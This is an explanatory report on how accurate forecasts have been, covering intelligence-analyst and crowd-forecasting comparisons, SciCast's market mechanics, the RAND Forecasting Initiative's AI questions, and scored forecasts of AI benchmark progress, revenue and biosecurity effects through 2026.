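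A 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues wrongly credited the result to superforecasters, and Arb's review repeated the mistake until a commenter objected. Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then conceded that "imprecise language" on the company's website had added to the confusion. They wrote that the company has no data comparing the accuracy of individual superforecasters with that of individual analysts, or directly comparing a superforecaster market with the ICPM. They stand by the 34.7% figure as a comparison of the project's methods with the ICPM.

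Some indirect evidence comes from a market for superforecasters only, which the project ran a year later. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit. If that had also been true the year before, a superforecaster market would have beaten the ICPM comfortably. This is plausible, but the comparison comes from a different year with different questions.

### Canadian analysts who attached numbers

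If a report gives numerical probabilities, researchers don't need readers to interpret its wording. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian assessment unit had made over about six years. In one example, which Mandel gave in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, the analysts wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

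These analysts were very well calibrated. On the measure Stastny and Lehner used, where lower is better, they scored 0.016, against 0.047 for the ICPM and 0.097 for the American reports. They were also good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones.

The analysts' remaining errors were mostly underconfidence. For instance, if events that analysts call 80% likely happen 90% of the time, the agency can learn this from its records and treat future forecasts of 80% as 90%. Mandel suggests this kind of correction, which resembles extremizing but needs only one forecaster with a long enough record.

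No crowd answered the same questions as the Canadian analysts, so the results don't show that analysts can match a crowd. They also don't show that forecasts must use numerals. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2018) covers 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used phrases such as "likely" that the researchers could translate into probabilities. These were also very well calibrated, and this did not seem to be because the topics were easy. Words may work nearly as well as numbers if everyone uses them in the same way. But the researchers could not translate the other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, so their accuracy is unknown.

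### What carries over to AI

These studies give AI policymakers a good reason to ask for numerical probabilities. Suppose a government institute reports that AI models "may soon" be able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One official might read this as a 20% chance and wait, while another reads it as 70% and starts drafting emergency rules. If the institute writes "40% by the end of 2028", both officials at least start from the same forecast, and the institute can check its record later.

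Some experts will resist giving numerical probabilities. Analysts told Lehner and Stastny that readers tend to mistake a number for the result of a formal statistical analysis. The institute could explain in a sentence that the number is a judgement. If it still prefers words, it can follow Lehner and Stastny's suggestion to ask colleagues what probability they infer from a draft and rewrite the passages where their answers differ.

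The case for pooling forecasts is also fairly strong, given how much the choice of formula changed the Good Judgment Project's results. An institute that already employs specialists could collect their separate forecasts and combine them with a well-chosen formula before looking for outsiders to replace them.

The comparisons with intelligence analysts provide little evidence about whether generalist forecasters would beat AI specialists, because the questions were about geopolitics and many of the ICPM's users may have been forecasting outside their own fields. Arb found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts in any subject. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well, and in an unpublished extension the forecasters did about 3% better. Arb suspected, without much confidence, that expertise would matter more in machine learning,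 because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work.

Inside information may also matter more for AI questions. The ICPM's traders had access to secrets but no obvious advantage over the project's market. However, a secret cable rarely settles whether a government will fall, while an engineer who has seen an unreleased model's test results may already know the answer to a question about them. A fair test would poll company engineers, outside specialists and generalists in the same way on the same AI questions, combine each group's answers with the same formula, and separately score the questions that inside information could have settled.

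## Government-backed platforms for forecasting technology and AI

The comparisons with intelligence analysts used mostly geopolitical questions. Two other projects covered topics closer to AI. One was SciCast, the play-money market on science and technology. The other was the prediction poll that began as Foretell and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each drew thousands of forecasters, but neither has produced evidence about accuracy as clear as ACE's.

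### SciCast's 40% claim

SciCast's main idea dates back to the Policy Analysis Market, for which Hanson designed a way to trade on combinations of events. The market's cancellation in 2003 stopped him from showing that the method worked. According to *Announcing*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the method went live in DAGGRE, an IARPA-funded market on world events. SciCast then replaced DAGGRE, with new software that could handle ten times as many users and questions.

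IARPA wanted about 10,000 experts in dozens of countries to forecast about 1,000 events a year between June 2013 and June 2015. Sample questions in IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* include how much Google Glass would cost when it went on general sale and when someone would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna. SciCast attracted more than 10,000 people but had only 700 to 800 questions. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) reported about 200 forecasts a day. If all the questions had been open at once, each would have received a new forecast about every four days.

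At first the team could not offer money or prizes. Activity jumped when it later tried small payments for taking part, but badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015, the team tested rewards for accuracy, offering $2,250 to each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135, about $64,000 in all.

IARPA states that independent testers found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than "current accuracy benchmarks". "Up to" suggests that SciCast did less well in other comparisons. IARPA doesn't name those benchmarks in its summary, though it mentions comparisons with forecasting methods used in universities, industry and intelligence agencies. The choice of benchmark matters because a 40% improvement on always answering 50% would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.15, while the same improvement on a good statistical model with a score of 0.10 would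 give 0.06, which would be far more impressive.

The 40% figure combines all subjects, with no separate result for computing, so SciCast could have been excellent on aviation and poor on software.

### How the automated market maker works

SciCast, like the intelligence agencies' classified market, used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule as an automatic trading partner. The software counts the shares it has sold in each possible answer, q₁, q₂ and so on, and calculates

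C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

where the operator chooses b and the sum covers all the answers. A trader pays whatever their purchase adds to C.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has yet traded on a yes-or-no question, so the price is 50%. C is then 100 × ln(1 + 1), or 69.3. A trader buys 50 "yes" shares, each of which pays one point if the event happens. C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4, so the trader pays about 28 points. The new price is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or 62.2%. The trader gains about 22 points (50 minus 28) if the event happens and loses about 28 if it doesn't.

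The same gains and losses can be calculated from the probabilities alone. Laskey and colleagues explain that a trader who moves an answer's probability from p to x receives b × ln(x/p) if that answer proves correct. Here the trader has moved "yes" from 50% to 62.2%, so if "yes" is correct the trader receives 100 × ln(0.622/0.5), or about 22. "No" has gone from 50% to 37.8%, so if "no" is correct the trader receives 100 × ln(0.378/0.5), or about −28.

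Like the Brier score, this rule rewards people for reporting what they believe. A trader who thinks the event is 62.2% likely expects to gain about 3 points by moving the price to 62.2%, but to lose about 5 points by moving it to 80%.

The software blocks any trade that could leave a trader with a negative balance. The operator can lose at most b × ln(N) on a question with N answers that start out equally likely. With b at 100, that is 69 points for a yes-or-no question and 161 for one with five answers. Points cost the operator nothing, but an agency that used cash would know its largest possible loss before opening the question.

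### How linked questions update one another

Unlike the classified market, SciCast let people link questions. A favourable aviation ruling would raise the forecast for drone deliveries, for example, and news about drone deliveries could also change the forecast for the ruling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new chip factory has a 50% chance of opening by June. The chance that a company trains a very large AI model by December is 60% if the factory opens and 20% if it does not, so it is 40% overall. A trader then learns something about the training run and raises that forecast from 40% to 70%. The original figures imply that the factory has a 75% chance of opening if the company trains the model and a 33% chance if it does not. The factory's new chance is therefore 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.33, or about 62%, up from 50%.

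This should help a market with few traders, since one piece of news can improve several forecasts. However, it also spreads mistakes. If the factory makes no difference to the training run, the new forecast of 62% for the training run is wrong, even though nobody has traded on that question.

Linking hundreds of questions is computationally hard. There are 2⁷⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers to 700 yes-or-no questions, a number with 211 digits, so no computer could store a probability for each one. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes software that stores only the direct links. If 700 questions formed a chain, with each linked only to the next, the software would need to store 1,399 probabilities. According to the paper, traders also don't have to be human, and a program could bet only on the cases it can assess.

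Another problem was checking that traders had enough points to cover their possible losses. Suppose b is 100, the model's probability is 50%, and a trader wants to raise it to 80% if the factory opens and lower it to 20% if it does not. Each half of the trade could lose about 92 points, so a simple system would set aside 183. But the software cancels the half that does not apply, so the trader can lose only about 92.

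The first version of the software handled this correctly but slowly, because it tracked every trader's holdings across all the questions. *SciCast* recommends keeping a separate record for each trader that covers only the questions they have traded, the approach developed in *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2014). These advances made a large linked market practical, but they don't show that linking the questions made its forecasts more accurate.

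### One platform, three hosts

Foretell began in 2020 at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with three scenarios for AI and US–China relations: the two countries reach a tense balance, tensions ease while the AI industry becomes more global, or globalisation breaks down and each country develops its own AI. CSET chose measurable signs of each scenario, such as US–China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported that Foretell had about 1,000 members to forecast them.

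INFER kept this emphasis on national competition after the University of Maryland took over in 2022. Its list of topics, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative later inherited, included which countries would lead in AI research, microelectronics, software and skilled workers. RAND partnered with Cultivate Labs, which had built the platform, in February 2024 and relaunched INFER under that name in September. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) counted 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, from people in 66 countries. A group of 50 "Pro Forecasters", whom the platform selected for their track records, consistently beat the crowd.

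The programme has since ended. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 409 questions, 298 of them scored, and 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. Each person made about 59 forecasts on average, compared with 44 on the classified market.

### What the crowd forecast about AI

The archive shows the crowd's last forecast before each question closed. The table scores six of these forecasts by squaring the gap between each answer's probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and adding up the results. For example, the crowd gave a 64% chance that no further Chinese chipmakers would face new export controls, 21% that one would and 15% that two or more would. None did, so the score is (1 − 0.64)² + 0.21² + 0.15², or 0.20. The last column gives the score of a forecast that treats every answer as equally likely.

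| Question | Crowd's favourite | What happened | Chance the crowd gave it | Score | Score for equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, 2021 | $30–40 billion (38%) | $40–50 billion | 13% | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Chinese imports of chips, 2022 | $380–410 billion (40%) | Over $410 billion | 36% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| US rank in AI skills, 2022 | Third (57%) | Fourth or lower | 21% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
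| EU scientific publications on AI, 2022 | At least 3,000 (84%) | At least 3,000 | 84% | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Chinese chipmakers under new US export controls, 2021 | None (64%) | None | 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| US federal law regulating AI before 2026 | No (99%) | No | 99% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

On four questions, the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than assigning equal probability to every outcome, and on two they were less accurate. Six questions are too few to estimate the crowd's overall accuracy, and they varied in difficulty.

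Forecasters scored worst on Foretell's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), a question about the equipment China needs to make its own chips. Only 59 people took part and they made 71 forecasts, so hardly anyone updated. Forecasting closed on 1 March 2021, with ten months of the year left, and the answer came in December 2022, nearly 22 months later.

The chip question, *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021), should have been easier because it stayed open until the end of the year it covered. Seventy people made 620 forecasts, but the crowd still slightly favored the wrong range. It guessed too low on both import questions, which might suggest a tendency to underestimate growth, but the two markets are closely related, so a single surge in demand could explain both errors.

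Some of the better scores are less impressive than they look. The top range in *How many AI scientific publications will be published by EU institutions* (2022) had no upper limit, so the crowd would have scored the same with 3,100 publications as with 30,000, a difference that would matter to a research minister. The miss on *How will the U.S. rank in AI skills penetration in 2022?* (2022) may not have mattered much, because the ranking measured how many LinkedIn members listed AI skills.

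Timing and wording also partly explain the 99% forecast on federal law. By early December 2025, Congress had less than a month to pass a bill and get it signed, so forecasting 1% for "yes" took little skill. *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* also had strict resolution criteria. Its background notes excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which both chambers had already passed, because that law bans publishing AI-generated intimate images without consent but does not regulate AI systems or their development. An official who saw only "99% no" might have concluded that Congress was doing nothing about AI.

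The export-control question, *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020), was a fairer test. It named five companies and left out two that had recently come under controls. US policy was tightening, so "none" was not an obvious answer. Forecasting closed nine months before the end of the year.

### Questions about products, not abilities

None of those six questions was about what AI systems would be able to do. The closest was probably *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, which was about whether the public would get GPT-5 in 2023. The crowd gave this a 2% chance, and it didn't happen. But GPT-4 had come out only that March, and OpenAI's chief executive had denied that work on a successor had begun. The rules also excluded updates such as a GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could have made its models far more capable that year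 without changing the answer.

Other AI questions from 2023 and 2024 were about how companies and governments would respond. The RAND Forecasting Initiative scored forecasts on whether Facebook or Twitter would label posts that AI might have written, whether any country would block access to OpenAI's models, and whether a streaming service would release an AI-generated film. In *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million*, the crowd correctly gave an 85% chance that such a song would pass 10 million plays on Spotify by June 2024. This was a good forecast of the technology's popularity, but it is little evidence of whether the crowd would have foreseen a sudden improvement in coding or biology.

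The platform's leaderboards don't show how accurate the crowd was, because they use relative Brier scores. Someone would have come first even if everyone had been badly wrong about AI. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, 11 of the top 16 people had forecast only one question, so luck probably explains many of the high places. The first-place forecaster, who had forecast 21 questions, is more likely to be skilled.

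### Attempts to compare the crowd with other groups

In February 2023, INFER and Britain's Cosmic Bazaar agreed to ask their forecasters the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. INFER (2023) said the platforms would look for disagreements and early warnings. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, while INFER was open to the public, so the arrangement could have tested whether officials or outsiders were better at forecasting AI.

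INFER's *Cosmic Fox Challenge* (2023) was too small to compare its two crowds of forecasters well. It was announced with ten shared questions, but none of the top 20 people on INFER's leaderboard for the project has a score on more than six. If two equally good crowds answered six questions, one or the other would win at least five about 22% of the time. The leaderboard ranks INFER's own forecasters and doesn't compare the two crowds.

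In mid-2023, INFER also invited prominent people in the AI industry to answer a series of its questions on the future of AI. This could have tested whether insiders forecast AI developments better, a question the studies of intelligence analysts left open. However, the prizes for INFER's regular forecasters did not depend on accuracy. INFER's *Mission* (2023) describes a random draw for people who had forecast on every question, with one entry for each forecast, so each change to a forecast improved a person's odds of winning, whether or not the change was sensible.

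RAND did publish one comparison of the crowd with experts. Its researchers wanted to know when China would be able to make advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips and are a main target of US export controls. They questioned the crowd and a Delphi panel, in which experts typically give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* assessed how useful each method was for a fast-moving field. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the same title (2026), the two groups identified similar factors, and the panel was slightly more accurate.

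This is only weak evidence that specialists have an advantage on technical questions. The study covered what China could do by 2026 and by 2030, and nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had announced only two questions on the subject, so one good guess could have decided the result.

### Influence on decisions and the closure

RAND's 2024 review described several uses for the forecasts. The lithography forecasts would "help inform proposed policy actions" on American leadership in AI, and a US government client had asked about subjects that included China's AI technology. The review thus identified actual or intended recipients of the forecasts, but no decision that changed because of them. To show such an effect, RAND would have needed to record what officials planned to do before they saw the forecasts.

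In May 2025, RAND (2025) still said the initiative aimed to become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions". The platform probably closed in 2026, though the closure notice in the archive gives no date or reason. The platform was still running in early December 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed 26 days left on the question about federal AI law, which could resolve as "no" only after 1 January 2026. The archive also lists seven seasons, which fits one a year from 2020 to 2026.

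The archive shows the questions, the crowd's forecasts and the leaderboards, but not individual forecasts or comments. Forecasters wrote 183,752 explanations, about nine for every ten forecasts. An official could have used these to see why the crowd underestimated the growth in China's chip imports, and whether anyone had argued for a higher figure.

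## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

The official platforms had few questions about what AI systems would be able to do. Outside government, researchers have put many such questions to crowds, superforecasters and AI specialists. Most are about benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, because these give a clear score on a given date. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, though not in every year. They have overestimated some of AI's effects in the wider world and underestimated others.

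### Early forecasts, 2016 to 2022

The oldest scored forecasts were somewhat better than guessing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored a 2016 survey in which AI experts predicted when machines would reach various milestones. The experts' Brier score was about 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In 2019 Metaculus ran a tournament of 100 AI questions that policymakers were expected to find useful. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 for the questions that had resolved.

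In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
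|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 43. Bad luck with timing made the error larger, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% even by then.

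AI specialists would probably have done no better that year. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too aggressive, and at least one person had told the research group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

The second year went better for people who followed the field closely. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following June, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that the results on both MATH and MMLU fell comfortably within his expected range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly missed on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

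### The 2022 tournament and the Olympiad gold medal

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. Three years later, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* assessed the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Four were about AI test results. The last was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

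| Result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

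Suppose the percentages are the chances forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A well-calibrated forecaster's figure would then be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and would average 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less by bad luck about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less, the experts' average, about once in 25.

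But the questions were not independent. Two of them tested mathematics, and the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four. If the four questions were effectively one, the superforecasters' result would occur one time in ten and the experts' one time in four. They were only partly related, so the tournament gives good but not overwhelming evidence that superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and only weak evidence that experts did.

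### The forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and got 421 respondents, mostly through its newsletter and social media. They were an unusual group, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how often those ranges contained it.

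| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
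| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those made in 2022. They were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench and nearly exact on the other two benchmarks. Across all five, about 81% of the forecast ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration.

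The FrontierMath forecast, however, was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the overall forecast looks precise because these errors offset each other. On Cybench, a test of hacking, some respondents reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

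Other forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. For instance, the group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%.

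*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes a social-media user's forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, by the end of 2025. When the forecast was checked, the best score was 37.2%. In November 2026, about a year after the forecast date, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had scored 74.2% with tools.

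General crowds and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, whereas people who already expected very rapid progress were roughly right about 2025 or predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

### Results so far for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040, but actual developments have already gone beyond a few of the forecasts.

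One forecast was about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts made those forecasts in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A year later, Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

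A 60% forecast for an event that happened gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 when scored as a yes-or-no question. But if the experts had spread that 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given the first year a chance of about 4%. An official who needed to know what AI could do in 2026 would have learned little from their forecast.

A later LEAP survey, in November and December 2025, asked for forecasts of scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, a reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and together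 they had solved three different problems.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. gentic.news (2026) reports that in early May 2026 superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach three or four hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached that level later in May.

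| Forecast | When made | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest METR horizon at 80% success | Early May 2026 | 3–4 hours by end of 2026 | Late May 2026 |

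All three forecasts were too slow, but overestimates could hardly have shown up yet. If a forecast says AI will reach some level by December, it can prove too low in May, but it can't prove too high until December is over. Early results will therefore be mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters are unbiased. The same applies to early scoring by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored a set of January predictions five months early, and had already concluded by March that the one for time horizons was too low.

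AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the successor to the 2025 survey, will provide a fair test. It invited predictions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for the end of 2026, so its questions have not yet resolved. Some of the forecasts seem likely to be too low, because benchmark scores have risen quickly. For example, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

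Specialists have revised their forecasts in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered their estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. After new models exceeded expectations in late 2025 and again in early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised its forecast towards faster progress. The *AI 2027* team's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. These changes may be sensible responses to news, but they mean that a specialist's long-range forecast can be out of date within a few months.

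### Errors about AI's effects

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, but the results differed by category. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts were also slightly too high for economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though this could have been chance. These differences are the best early support for a simple theory that forecasters may expect too little from AI in tests and too much in practice.

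However, some of those measures are weak indicators of AI's practical importance. One covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto also noted that paper counts over six months may depend on when conferences are held. In addition, most of the questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Most forecasters in one biology survey underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert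 level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

That error would have mattered to a government. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. An official who relied on the experts' forecast of when AI would reach that level would have planned for a 0.3% annual risk into the 2030s, even though the experts' own estimates implied that the risk was already 1.5%.

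A later laboratory trial had the opposite result. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

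| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, as the two percentages represent only about five and four people. But a 27% success rate would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group. An AI model that can answer a virologist's questions on paper evidently does not necessarily make a beginner competent in the lab.

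Respondents to the 2025 survey were among the most enthusiastic people about AI anywhere, but they expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so it grew about 4.8 times in a year. *AI 2027* was closer on OpenAI alone, predicting $18 billion when the outcome was about $20 billion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, but the survey's large underestimate is hard to reconcile with the theory that forecasters overestimate adoption in general.

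Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. Some respondents with much higher forecasts expected job losses or safety worries to raise the figure.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than guessing 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

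There is too little evidence to tell in which direction forecasts about AI regulation tend to err. The State of AI Report (2026), which an investor produces yearly, grades its own predictions on politics as well as technology. It had predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. The report marked this "partial" because opposition became a campaign issue, but its effect on the results was unresolved at publication. The prediction had no probability and no strict rule for what counted as "sway", so it cannot be scored like the other forecasts.

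### Superforecasters, specialists and trend lines

Superforecasters were more accurate than other volunteers on geopolitics year after year, but they have no such general lead on AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. The experts were closer on all four AI questions, but one of two equally good groups would be closer on all four one time in eight by chance if the questions were independent, and more often if they were related.

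The order was reversed in the laboratory trial, with superforecasters closest and virologists furthest away. Those differences were not statistically significant either, because there were only 17 virologists.

Starting from how often similar things have happened before, as the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to do, could explain both results. This method tends to produce forecasts of modest change, and the superforecasters expected less from AI than the specialists did both on the benchmarks, where the outcome was high, and in the laboratory, where it was low. People who forecast this way will look skilled when little changes and unskilled when a lot does. To separate skill from this tendency, researchers would need many more questions, on subjects whose outcomes are not all linked.

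Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected spending to train the largest models to grow more slowly than Epoch estimated from past data. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, compared with Epoch's estimate of 34% to 91%.

Superforecasters may now be moving closer to the experts' view. In 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 is the technology of a century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved, but it is too early to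 know which group is more accurate.

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the recent trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median was slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

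The rules did well partly because many of the tournament's questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule works poorly for AI. It would have predicted 6.9% on MATH in 2022. Continuing the trend is a stronger baseline, but it has also produced forecasts that were too low when growth sped up. Many respondents to the 2025 survey assumed that revenue would double or triple again. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling gives $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion.

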